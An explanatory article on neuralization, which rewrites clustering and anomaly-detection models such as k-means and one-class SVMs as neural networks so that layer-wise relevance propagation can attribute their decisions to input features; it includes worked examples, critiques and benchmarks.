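# Neuralization: explaining clustering and anomaly detection models by rewriting them as neural networks

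## What neuralization does and when it is needed

Neuralization rewrites a trained model as a neural network that makes the same decisions, without retraining it. Researchers use it to explain clustering models, which sort data into groups, and anomaly detection models, which pick out data points that do not fit the rest, since neither kind is always built as a neural network. A backward pass through the new network can then trace a single decision to the input features behind it, such as the pixels of a photo or the entries in a medical record.

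The method comes from a group around Jacob Kauffmann, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller at the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin). Several of the researchers, including Montavon and Müller, also work at BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) first applied the method to an anomaly detector called the one-class support vector machine, in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*. In that preprint's abstract they wrote that the method "recomposes" the model, and by the 2020 journal version in *Pattern Recognition*, Kauffmann and colleagues called this step neuralization. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to clustering in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*. They revised this preprint in December 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* published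 it in 2024.

### What a score or a cluster label leaves open

Suppose a factory runs an anomaly detector on photos of its products, and an inspector wants to know why it flagged one product as defective. Or suppose a hospital has clustered its patient records, and a doctor wants to know why one patient ended up in group 3.

An anomaly detector of this kind learns from examples that are mostly normal. For each new data point, it computes an anomaly score that grows as the point moves away from the normal data. Nobody has shown it any defects, so it has no list of defect types to choose from. Clustering models also learn without labels. The widely used k-means algorithm represents each cluster by its centroid, the mean of its points, and assigns each new point to the cluster with the nearest centroid.

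The inspector gets an output such as "7.4", and the doctor gets one such as "group 3". The inspector cannot tell from 7.4 whether the cause is a scratch on the casing or a reflection from the ceiling lamp, and the two call for different responses. The doctor could look at typical members of group 3, but this helps only partly because, as Kauffmann and colleagues point out, such prototypes do not show which of their features made them typical.

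Feature attribution is one way to answer both questions. It gives each input feature a number, called its relevance, for a single decision. The relevance is positive if the feature supports the decision and negative if it counts against it. For images, drawing these numbers as colours over the pixels gives a heatmap.

In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a neural network predicted low strength for a sample of concrete. Attribution traced the prediction to low cement content and a below-average age, partly offset by a high quantity of blast furnace slag. A reader who does not know what blast furnace slag is will not get much from the last part, because attribution explains a prediction in terms of features the reader must already understand.

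### Layer-wise relevance propagation on a small network

Neuralization uses an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers. LRP starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the input features.

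Take a network with two input features, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and gives zero if the sum is negative. For the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, let the network compute:

- h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 + 2 = 4
- h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 4 − 1 = 3
- output = 2h₁ + h₂ = 8 + 3 = 11

The simplest LRP rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's sum. The output is 11, and h₁ contributed 8 and h₂ contributed 3, so their relevances are 8 and 3. The two features contributed 2 each to h₁, so each receives half of its relevance, which is 4. At h₂, x₁ contributed +4 and x₂ contributed −1, for a sum of 3. Their shares are therefore 4/3 and −1/3, and they receive 4 and −1 from h₂'s relevance of 3.

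| | Relevance from h₁ | Relevance from h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| x₂ | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Neuron k, with relevance Rₖ, passes Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ to its input neuron i, where a is a neuron's activation and w is a connection's weight. The relevances add up to 11 in every layer. This property, called conservation, means that the explanation accounts for the whole output and nothing more.

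Conservation is a fairly weak requirement, though. Suppose we split the relevance at h₂ in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, 4 to 1. Then x₁ would get 2.4 and x₂ would get 0.6. The totals would be 6.4 and 4.6, which still sum to 11, but x₂ would receive credit for a neuron whose activation it lowered. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample and conclude that conservation alone neither determines a unique explanation nor guarantees a meaningful one, so the choice of rule needs further justification.

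Deep Taylor decomposition offers one by deriving the rule at each neuron from a first-order Taylor expansion. Each input's term is the slope of the function with respect to that input times the input's difference from its value at a reference point. The function equals zero at this reference point, called the root point, so the terms account for the function's full value. At h₂, the root point (0, 0) gives 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, just as above, while the root point (0.5, 1) gives 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The root point is what the data point is compared with, so choosing a different one can change the explanation.

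### Rewriting the model and propagating its output

LRP works only on models that have layers, and k-means does not appear to have any. A k-means model is a list of centroids and a rule for comparing a data point's distances to them. Kernel models, such as the one-class support vector machine, also have no obvious layers. They store some of the training points, called support vectors, and add up a new data point's similarities to them.

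Kauffmann and his co-authors found a way to reorganise these computations into layers. A first layer of linear functions or distances compares the data point with the centroids or support vectors. One or more pooling layers then combine the results, typically by taking a minimum, a maximum or a smooth version of either. For k-means, the network is a linear layer followed by a minimum. For the one-class support vector machine, it is a layer of distances followed by a soft minimum, a smooth function whose value is close to its smallest input.

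A formula gives the network's weights from the parameters of the trained model, so the network needs no training. Kauffmann and colleagues note that their method for anomalies does not even require access to the training data. This is useful because the person who needs the explanation may have only the finished model.

After the model is rewritten as a neural network, LRP propagates the network's output back through the pooling layers to determine which centroids or support vectors mattered for this particular decision. In the first layer, it turns that result into relevances for the input features. For clustering, the combination of rewriting and propagation is called neuralization-propagation, or NEON.

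A rewritten network can make the same decisions as the original model without producing the same output values. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) show this for a two-class support vector machine in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. The original output forms peaks and troughs around the training points, where its slope often does not point towards the boundary between the classes. The rewritten network's output does not have these peaks and troughs, but it always has the same sign as the original output, so the boundary stays in the same place. The rewriting therefore provides the layers that LRP needs and replaces the function with one that is easier to explain.

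### Substitute models and repeated queries

A more obvious way to explain a clustering is to train a second, easy-to-read model to imitate it. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, the few techniques for interpreting clusters before NEON mostly did this with decision trees. A tree small enough to read may not match the clustering everywhere, so the user has to trade readability against faithfulness.

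Even if the tree matched the clustering on all the available data, it could rely on different features. For example, if age and blood pressure rise together in the patient records, the clustering might depend on blood pressure while the tree splits on age, and the two would agree on nearly every patient. The tree would then give the doctor a wrong explanation of the clustering. Kauffmann and colleagues worry in particular about the Clever Hans effect, where a model is right for the wrong reasons. A substitute could introduce such a flaw or hide one that the original has. Neuralization avoids this problem to the extent that the network is the original computation in another form.

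Another family of methods leaves the model as it is and queries it many times. Occlusion removes one feature or image patch and records how far the output drops. SHAP removes features in many combinations to estimate Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Integrated gradients adds up the function's slope at a series of points between a reference point and the data point.

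All these queries take time. Samek and colleagues measured the speed of each method on VGG-16, an image classifier. Occlusion produced 2.4 explanations per second, integrated gradients 5.8, and LRP 204.1.

Removing features one at a time can also hide their importance. If a scratch covers forty pixels, blanking any one of them leaves the other thirty-nine, so the score hardly changes and every pixel looks unimportant. SHAP reduces the problem by removing features together, but this requires more queries.

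Occlusion and SHAP work on any model, including one on someone else's server that returns only its outputs. Neuralization requires the model's parameters and a known way of rewriting that type of model. Someone who lacks either must query the model or explain a substitute model instead.

### Testing an explanation by flipping features

Explanation methods are hard to compare because the correct explanation is generally unknown. The usual workaround is the feature-flipping test, called pixel-flipping when the data are images. The tester ranks the features by relevance, then removes all the features one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation found the features the model depends on, the output should fall quickly. The tester can also start from an empty data point and add features in the same order, in which case the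 output should rise quickly. The area under the resulting curve summarizes the result in one number.

"Removing" a feature means replacing it with another value, and the result depends partly on that value. A common choice is to draw a plausible value given the remaining features. Anomaly detection needs a modified version of the test, since blanking out a pixel can make an image more anomalous.

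A fast drop is also not always a good sign. When Samek and colleagues ran the test on image classifiers, integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop. Yet a picture of a dog still looked almost intact after they had removed 10% of its pixels. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive but had missed much of the pattern that made the image a dog. The test imperfectly measures faithfulness to the model, and it doesn't measure whether a person can make sense of the heatmap.

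With those reservations, the test gives some idea of how much the rewriting helps. Bley and colleagues ran it on eleven datasets, with support vector machines and with k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify a new data point by the classes of the training points closest to it. Both are supervised models, so the results are only indirect evidence about clustering and anomaly detection, but the procedure is the same. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better.

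To separate the effect of the rewriting from that of LRP, they first explained the original support vector machines with a simple method, the slope of the function times the input. Applying the same method to the rewritten networks improved the scores on all eleven datasets, and replacing it with LRP improved them further. So part of the benefit comes from the rewriting itself.

LRP on the rewritten support vector machines ranked first or second among the methods compared on eight of the eleven datasets. On the nearest-neighbour classifiers, it beat occlusion and SHAP on nine. LRP's lead was widest on chest X-rays, where it scored 0.189, SHAP 0.850 and occlusion 0.880, probably because changing a single pixel seldom changes the outcome of a vote. SHAP won in some cases, including on a dataset of car ratings. It used only ten random removal sequences per explanation, and more would likely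 have narrowed the gap. LRP took about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

LRP's advantage over other methods depends mostly on how nonlinear the model is. It was largest where the support vector machine reacted sharply to small differences between data points. When the model is nearly linear, the choice between LRP and occlusion, SHAP or integrated gradients hardly matters. For one breast cancer dataset, the best setting gave a very smooth, nearly linear model, and LRP scored 0.503 while the other three methods all scored 0.505.

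## Explaining why a data point is scored as an anomaly

A data point is normal if it resembles at least one stored example and anomalous if it is far from all of them. Kauffmann and colleagues built their 2018 method on this difference. To check whether a photo shows an aeroplane, a program can compare it with many stored aeroplanes and keep the best match, which makes normality a maximum over similarities. Detecting photos without an aeroplane this way would take far too many templates, one for every possible such photo. It is much easier to measure the distance to each stored aeroplane and keep the smallest. If that distance is large, the photo is far from every stored aeroplane, so anomaly is a minimum over distances.

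Kauffmann and colleagues also explain normality and anomaly differently, using support vectors (the examples the model has stored) for normality and input features for anomaly. Suppose a model has stored one example and the new point coincides with it. The point is as normal as it can be, and moving it a given distance in any direction makes it less normal by the same amount, so no feature deserves more credit than another. We can only name the stored example that it matches. Now suppose the new point lies very far from a group of stored examples. They are all about equally far away, so it hardly matters which is nearest. The explanation should instead give the direction in which the point departs from them, which we can describe by input features.

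### The one-class support vector machine as a network

The one-class support vector machine gives each of its support vectors uⱼ, the training points it has stored, a positive weight αⱼ. The weights add up to 1. For a new point x, it computes

g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ · exp(−‖x − uⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The exponential is the Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity. It equals 1 when x coincides with uⱼ and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Typical points get a high g(x). Each term of this sum is the relevance of its support vector, so we can explain why a point is normal by reading off the terms.

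The function g(x) is less useful as a measure of anomaly because it flattens out far from the data. With a single support vector, it is about 10⁻²² at a distance of ten bandwidths and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at twenty, both practically zero. Kauffmann and colleagues require that an anomaly score is never negative and that it grows like a power of the distance when a point moves far from the data. The negative logarithm of g(x) meets this requirement, and is 50 at ten bandwidths and 200 at twenty.

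The logarithm also reveals the layers. If we move each weight into the exponent, every term of the sum becomes exp(−hⱼ), and the score becomes a network with two layers:

- Distances: hⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² / 2σ² − log αⱼ
- Soft minimum: score = −log Σⱼ exp(−hⱼ)

The smallest hⱼ contributes the largest term to the sum, so the result stays close to the minimum. For inputs of 3 and 8, for example, the result is 2.99. The term −log αⱼ places support vectors with small weights slightly further away. The network involves no approximation and ranks data points exactly as the original model does.

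Other kernels need different layers. The t-Student kernel, 1/(a + ‖x − uⱼ‖^q), decreases more slowly with distance. For this kernel, the score is the number of support vectors divided by g(x), and the pooling layer is a harmonic mean, which also depends mostly on its smallest inputs.

### From the score to the features

LRP first divides the score among the support vectors. Deep Taylor decomposition requires a root point, where the soft minimum is zero. Subtracting the same amount from every hⱼ lowers the soft minimum by exactly that amount, so subtracting the score itself brings it to zero. Along this path the soft minimum is linear, and its slope with respect to hⱼ is pⱼ = exp(−hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−hₖ). Multiplying the slope by the change in hⱼ gives the relevance of support vector j:

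Rⱼ = pⱼ · score

The shares pⱼ add up to 1, so this step conserves the score. The nearest support vectors get the largest shares, which is why the rule is called min-take-most.

The next step divides each support vector's relevance among the features. The squared distance is a sum of squared differences, one per feature, and each feature receives relevance in proportion to its squared difference. A first-order Taylor expansion at the support vector cannot produce this rule, because the gradient of the squared distance is zero there. Kauffmann and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients for this step. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) used the second-order terms of the expansion, which lead to the same division.

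A small example shows both rules at work. It uses the form in Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, where the soft minimum is a generalized mean of the N squared distances dⱼ:

score = −(1/γ) · log( (1/N) · Σⱼ exp(−γdⱼ) )

The larger γ is, the closer the score is to the smallest squared distance. For example, with stored points (0, 0) and (2, 0), a new point (3, 4), and γ = 0.125, the squared distances are 25 and 17, and the score is 20.04. The new point differs from (0, 0) by 3 in the first feature and 4 in the second, so the two features split the relevance of (0, 0) in the ratio 9 to 16. For (2, 0), the differences are 1 and 4, so the ratio is 1 to 16.

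| Stored point | Squared distance | Share | Relevance | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 0.27 | 5.39 | 1.94 | 3.45 |
| (2, 0) | 17 | 0.73 | 14.65 | 0.86 | 13.79 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 20.04 | 2.80 | 17.24 |

The second feature receives most of the relevance because its value is 0 in both stored points and 4 in the new point. Under these rules, no feature can receive negative relevance, because squares are never negative. Such an explanation therefore cannot show that a feature made the point look more normal.

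The feature relevances add up to the score in the example, but under the 2018 rule they can add up to less. Part of the 2018 score comes from the terms −log αⱼ, which do not measure a difference in any feature, and the rule leaves some of this part unassigned. If both stored points have a weight of ½ and σ = 2, the 2018 score is 2.50, which is the same 20.04 multiplied by γ, but the feature relevances add up to only 2.23. The loss is most visible when a data point coincides with a support vector. If that support vector has a weight of ½ and the other is far away, the score is 0.69 and the features receive none of it. The problem is small for very anomalous points, because the loss can never exceed the average of −log αⱼ weighted by the shares pⱼ, while the score keeps growing with distance.

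### Density estimators, autoencoders and deep one-class models

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues fitted three other kinds of detector into a common network of up to three layers. One layer extracts features, the next measures distances, and the last pools those distances.

| Model | Features | Distance to | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Input features | Each support vector | Soft minimum |
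| Kernel density estimator | Input features | Each training point | Soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | Input features | The model's own reconstruction | None |
| Deep one-class model | Output of a neural network | The origin | None |

Kernel density estimation measures how densely the training data lie around a point by adding up the point's similarities to every training point. It works like a one-class support vector machine that keeps all the training points and weights them equally, so the same two rules apply.

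An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal data, it usually rebuilds anomalies badly, so the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction serves as the anomaly score. To explain this score, Kauffmann and colleagues treat the reconstruction as a constant, which makes each pixel's relevance its own squared reconstruction error. The weak point of this scheme is that it ignores how the reconstruction depends on the input. A scratch in one corner can spoil the reconstruction elsewhere, and the pixels there then get relevance even though the fault is in the corner.

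*Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite assumption. It holds the input constant and treats the error as a function of the reconstruction alone. Each output neuron starts with its own squared error, as before, but LRP then propagates this relevance back through the whole autoencoder to the input pixels. In the paper's example of a damaged hazelnut, the plain reconstruction errors marked the damage along with the nut's outline and some of the background, while the propagated relevance concentrated on the damage. A single image is weak evidence, however, and the method still leaves out part of the input's effect on the error, because it accounts for the effect through the reconstruction but not the direct one.

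A deep one-class model uses a neural network to map each input to a set of features. Training draws normal data towards the origin, and the squared distance from the origin is the anomaly score. This score is the sum of the squared features, so each feature's relevance is its square, which ordinary LRP then propagates back to the pixels. For photos of products, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues took 4,096 features from the image classifier VGG-16 and rescaled them, so most of the path from score to pixels ran through a conventional deep network.

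### Testing the explanations

The 2018 experiments mostly used images. For large images, Kauffmann and colleagues cut out small overlapping patches, scored each one and added up the scores. In one demonstration, they trained a one-class support vector machine on the 7 × 7 pixel patches of a single image and explained what was unusual in that image. It was a picture of a grid, to which they had added a circle too faint for the human eye to see. The heatmap highlighted the altered edges, but a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, did not. In another picture, the heatmap marked a small defect but also some lamps.

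A more demanding test used images whose anomalies had known causes. Each training image had two panels, with a handwritten digit of one class on the left, say a 0, and nothing on the right. Kauffmann and colleagues then presented three kinds of image:

- A new 0 with a blank right panel. Neither panel should receive relevance.
- A 0 with some other digit on the right. Only the right panel should receive relevance.
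- Wrong digits on both sides. Both panels should receive relevance.

The paper compared the method with a Gaussian density model that treats every pixel separately, and repeated the test for all ten digits. Both approaches handled the first two kinds of image well, apart from a little stray relevance on normal images. When both panels were anomalous, the Gaussian model assigned little relevance to the left one. Pixels on the right had never varied during training, so the model divided any deviation there by a tiny variance, which made the right panel's relevance much larger than the left's.

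This result supports the one-class support vector machine more than it supports the explanation method. The Gaussian score is a sum with one term per pixel, so its explanation describes the model accurately, and the fault lay in the score.

The feature-flipping test compares explanations of the same model, but blacking out pixels can raise an anomaly score even when the explanation is correct. Kauffmann and colleagues instead represented each data point as a table of its differences from every support vector, with one row per pixel. To remove a pixel, they set its row to zero, as if the data point matched every support vector at that pixel. The score falls with each removal, and the point counts as normal once every row is zero. No real image could match more than one support vector exactly, so the test takes place in an artificial space.

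They ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, with a model trained on 30,000 random patches. Relevance from the two propagation rules made the score fall fastest for all the kernels in the main comparison. The other methods failed in different ways:

- Sensitivity analysis ranks pixels by the squared slope of the score. Halfway between two equally weighted support vectors the slope along the line joining them is zero, however far apart they are, so the method can miss the features that separate the point from both.
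- The nearest-neighbour baseline uses the squared differences from the closest support vector alone. Its explanation jumps when a different support vector becomes the closest. With exponential kernels it tended to perform about as well as the full method.
- The Sobel filter does not use the model at all, and it was not competitive. Neither was the squared difference from an average patch.

The test somewhat favours the new method, because it removes the same coordinate differences that the method uses to divide relevance. The nearest-neighbour baseline performs about as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from those differences, and that pooling over several support vectors adds less when one of them dominates.

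In a last experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a model on messages that annotators had unanimously judged free of personal attacks, recording only which words each message contained. In one sarcastic attack, "fantastic" received more relevance than "idiot". The model could not detect sarcasm, but "fantastic" was rare in neutral messages. Common words such as "the" and "to" also received relevance because they were missing from the message. The explanation shows only what is unusual, so a reader who took the highlighted words for insults would misunderstand it.

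### The critique of deep Taylor decomposition

The propagation rules are based on deep Taylor decomposition, and Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argued that this framework can justify almost any explanation. Their proofs concern ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero when their weighted sum is negative. These networks are piecewise linear, so a first-order Taylor expansion is only guaranteed to be exact if the root point and the data point lie on the same linear piece. Sixt and Landgraf tested four common LRP rules on a small random network, and every rule placed some root points on a different piece from the data point. For one rule, the network had even the same slope at the root point as at the data point in only 38.7% of cases.

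They also proved that if the root points stay fixed when the data point moves slightly, the method reduces to the network's slope times the difference between the data point and the root point. If the root points move with the data point, a suitable choice of them can produce any explanation.

The min-take-most rule holds up fairly well against this criticism, because there is a principled reason for choosing its root point. The soft minimum curves in every direction except the one in which all distances change equally, so the root point that Kauffmann and colleagues chose is the only one whose terms add up exactly to the score. In the worked example, it replaces the squared distances 25 and 17 with 4.96 and −3.04, which looks odd because no data point could have a negative squared distance. But if we expanded at (0, 0), where the soft minimum is also zero, the stored points would receive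 12.5 and 8.5, with more going to the one further away, and the sum would be 21 instead of 20.04. Sixt and Landgraf found no such principled reason for choosing root points in ReLU networks.

The step from support vectors to features is more open to criticism because it treats the shares, 0.27 and 0.73 in the example, as constants. Sixt and Landgraf object to the same kind of assumption in deep networks. Kauffmann and colleagues defend it for cases where one support vector dominates or where all distances change by the same amount. In the example, changing x₂ alters both squared distances equally, but changing x₁ does not. Moving x₁ from 3 to 1 would make the shares equal, and the rule attributes none of that effect to x₁.

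Deep one-class models are the most at risk of explanations that ignore their later layers, because relevance passes through many ReLU layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, in *When Explanations Lie*, had already found that explanations from deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of later layers. Sixt and Landgraf saw a similar problem in a network that answers questions about pictures, where one LRP rule gave a heatmap for a wrong answer that looked the same as the heatmap for the right one. They acknowledge that combining different rules can restore the difference between output classes, but maintain that the heatmaps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

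*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which Montavon and Müller co-wrote, partly defends LRP against tests that randomize a network's upper layers and expect the explanation to change. Binder and colleagues showed that heatmaps of pure noise do very well on such tests. They also argued that a good explanation should stay partly the same, because a feature that the lower layers ignore remains irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. In their occlusion tests, several variants of LRP clearly outperformed slope-based methods that score better under randomization. These findings weaken the case for rejecting LRP because of randomization tests alone, but they do not explain why a right and a wrong answer should have the same heatmap, or give a rule for choosing root points in a deep network.

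## Explaining why a data point belongs to a cluster

An anomaly score depends on how far a data point is from the stored examples, but cluster membership depends on how the point's distance to one centroid compares with its distances to the others. A point may be far from every centroid and still clearly belong to one cluster, because the other centroids are even further away. An explanation therefore has to show which features bring the point closer to its own centroid than to the others. Kauffmann and colleagues developed such explanations for several clustering models, starting with k-means, in the 2021 revision of their paper on NEON.

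### K-means as a two-layer network

Suppose k-means has assigned a point x to cluster c, whose centroid is μc. For each rival cluster k, we take the squared distance to the rival centroid and subtract the squared distance to the point's own centroid:

hₖ = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μc‖²

Both squared distances contain the term ‖x‖², which cancels. What remains is linear in x:

hₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ, with wₖ = 2(μc − μₖ) and bₖ = ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μc‖²

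The value hₖ is positive if x is closer to the centroid of cluster c than to centroid k. The point belongs to cluster c if this holds for every other cluster, so it is enough to check that the smallest value, f = minₖ hₖ, is positive. A network with one linear neuron for each other cluster, followed by a minimum, computes f and reproduces the k-means assignments exactly.

LRP first divides f among the rivals with the min-take-most rule:

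Rₖ = f · exp(−βhₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βhⱼ)

The stiffness β controls how much the nearest rival dominates. At β = 0 all rivals get equal shares. When β is very high, the nearest one gets everything, so the explanation changes abruptly whenever a different rival becomes the nearest. Kauffmann and colleagues set β to one over the mean of f across the dataset. In their tests this was close to the best value, and a poor choice of β usually did little harm.

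The second rule divides each rival's relevance among the features in proportion to (xᵢ − mᵢₖ) · wᵢₖ, where mₖ is the midpoint between the two centroids. Since hₖ is zero at the midpoint, these terms add up to hₖ, and the rule conserves relevance.

For example, suppose the centroids are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), the point is (1, 1), and β = 0.125, the recommended setting if the mean score is 8. The squared distances from the point to the centroids are 2, 10 and 26, so the point belongs to the first cluster. The hidden values are 8 and 24, and the output is 8.

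| Rival centroid | hₖ | Share | Relevance | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 8 | 0.88 | 7.05 | 7.05 | 0 |
| (0, 6) | 24 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 8.00 | 7.05 | 0.95 |

The point belongs to its cluster mainly because x₁ is low, which separates it from the nearest rival.

The simplest rule in the 2019 version of the paper used the origin as its reference point instead of the midpoint. For the rival at (4, 0), the hidden value of 8 is the sum of −8 from x₁ and 16 from the constant bₖ, so that rule would count x₁ as evidence against membership. Its result would also change if someone shifted all the data by the same amount, such as by converting temperatures from Celsius to Kelvin. Such a shift has no effect when the midpoint is the reference.

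The contribution of feature i, (xᵢ − mᵢₖ) · wᵢₖ, equals (xᵢ − μᵢₖ)² − (xᵢ − μᵢc)². This is how much closer the point is to its own centroid than to the rival's in that feature alone. Unlike in the anomaly rules, a contribution can be negative. If the rival were at (4, 1), x₁ would contribute 8, and x₂ would contribute −1 because the point matches the rival in the second feature.

### When the result is a Shapley value

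When there are only two clusters, the feature relevances equal the Shapley values of f, with the midpoint between the centroids as the reference point. For more clusters, Kauffmann and colleagues prove that relevances equal Shapley values only in the step from the output to the rival clusters, and only when β = 0. The reference point for this result is equidistant from all the centroids, and such a point may not exist when the data have few dimensions.

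In the example it does exist, at (2, 3). If we start there and change only x₁ to 1, or change only x₂, the point is still tied between two clusters and f stays at zero. Changing both raises f to 8, so each feature's Shapley value is 4. NEON's values of 7.05 and 0.95 differ because at β = 0.125 the nearest rival counts for much more than the distant one. The Shapley results therefore support the method's two limiting cases but do not cover its usual setting.

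### Kernel, deep and other clustering models

The boundaries between k-means clusters are flat. Kernel k-means allows curved ones by measuring similarity with a kernel, usually the Gaussian one. Kauffmann and colleagues represent each cluster by several support vectors and take a soft minimum over the squared distances to them. The network then has four layers:

- Linear layer: each neuron compares the distances to one support vector of the point's own cluster and one of a rival cluster.
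- Soft maximum over the support vectors of the point's own cluster.
- Soft minimum over the support vectors of the rival cluster.
- Minimum over the rival clusters.

This network matches standard kernel k-means exactly only if all the centroids have the same norm in the kernel's feature space. In that space, a point's squared distance to a centroid is 1 − 2s + n, where s is the point's average similarity to the cluster's members and n, the centroid's squared norm, is the members' average similarity to each other. The network uses only s. Suppose n is 0.9 for a tight cluster and 0.5 for a loose one, and a point's s is 0.4 for the tight cluster and 0.3 for the loose one. The squared distances are then 1.1 and 0.9, so kernel k-means assigns the point to the loose cluster, but the network assigns it to the tight one. Kauffmann and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their experiments by training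 a clustering model that already used the soft minimum.

The first layer needs a neuron for every pair of support vectors. Ten support vectors per cluster give 100 neurons for each rival cluster, but a thousand would give a million. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend using about ten per cluster or evaluating only the part of the network that affects the result. They also scale down the relevance of weakly active neurons in this layer because these give no clear direction in the input, so the feature relevances may not add up to the output.

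Deep clustering is easier to rewrite because a neural network already computes the features. If the model applies k-means to those features, we add the linear layer and the minimum on top and use ordinary LRP rules for the layers below. If the model uses a softmax function to give each cluster a probability, the same two layers compute the logarithm of the ratio between the cluster's probability and that of the most probable other cluster. We can use a slightly different network to explain why the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Models that base their probabilities on Student's t-distribution cannot be rewritten this way.

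DBSCAN, hierarchical clustering and spectral clustering work on other principles, so Kauffmann and colleagues propose fitting the kernel k-means network to the finished clusters and explaining the fitted network. The fitted network is then a substitute model, with the risks that neuralization is supposed to avoid. They argue that the risk is smaller than with a generic classifier because kernel k-means and the original clustering method both rely on distances between data points. This is plausible, but their benchmark does not include such a case.

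### One function, several networks

Two networks can compute the same function but lead to different explanations. In the 2019 version, Kauffmann and colleagues proved that two networks for kernel k-means are equivalent. The "naive" network computes the distances to all support vectors, takes a soft minimum for each cluster, and then subtracts the results. The "improved" network subtracts the distances first, in a linear layer, and then pools. They preferred the improved network, although it has many more neurons, because each neuron in its first layer responds to a particular direction in the input space.

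The k-means example shows the effect of this choice. A naive network would first compute the squared distances 2, 10 and 26 and then subtract. The common z⁺ rule of LRP passes relevance only to inputs with a positive contribution, so all the relevance would go to the distance to the rival and none to the distance to the point's own centroid. If we then divide each squared distance among the features as in anomaly detection, x₁ gets 6.38 and x₂ gets 1.62, instead of 7.05 and 0.95. The simplest LRP rule, which allows negative relevance, gives 7.05 and 0.95 on the naive network too, so the explanation depends on the combination of network and rule.

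In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that an attribution method should give the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, a property they called implementation invariance, and pointed out that LRP lacks it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using an LRP rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6.

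The effect can be much larger in deep networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes adding two neurons with cancelling effects to an image classifier. The output stays the same, but the z⁺ rule then assigns nearly all the relevance to image regions that have no connection to the output.

This objection is particularly serious for neuralization because the researchers choose the network's layers, whereas an ordinary neural network already has them. Proving that the network is equivalent shows that it makes the same decisions as the original model, but the explanation needs a separate justification, such as the argument about directions or a good test result.

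Integrated gradients and occlusion avoid part of the problem because they use only the function's outputs and slopes. But they still need a score to explain, and a clustering model supplies only a label. The function f is one of many that are positive in exactly the region that belongs to a cluster.

### How well the explanations do in a benchmark

Kauffmann and colleagues ran the feature-flipping test on 16 combinations of model and dataset. They added features to an empty data point and recorded whether the model assigned it to the right cluster. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For the deep models, the features were 256 feature maps from the middle of VGG-16.

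NEON had the best score in 14 of the 16 settings. The table shows some of its clearest wins, a near tie, and both losses. SCAN is a deep clustering model that learns to group images without labels.

| Model and data | Clusters | NEON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, hepatitis data | 8 | 80.19 | 77.56 (integrated gradients) |
| K-means, census data | 7 | 95.21 | 95.12 (squared features) |
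| Kernel k-means, sales data | 6 | 87.21 | 87.28 (squared features) |
| K-means on VGG-16 features, photos | 100 | 65.09 | 53.34 (squared features) |
| SCAN, photos | 10 | 85.76 | 75.69 (occlusion) |
| SCAN, photos | 1,000 | 23.40 | 32.45 (squared features) |

The "squared features" baseline ranks features by their squared values, without using the clustering model. Kauffmann and colleagues had standardized the tabular data, so there the baseline picks out unusual values. It nearly ties with NEON on the census and sales data, which suggests that on these datasets the test can hardly distinguish an explanation of the model from a list of unusual features.

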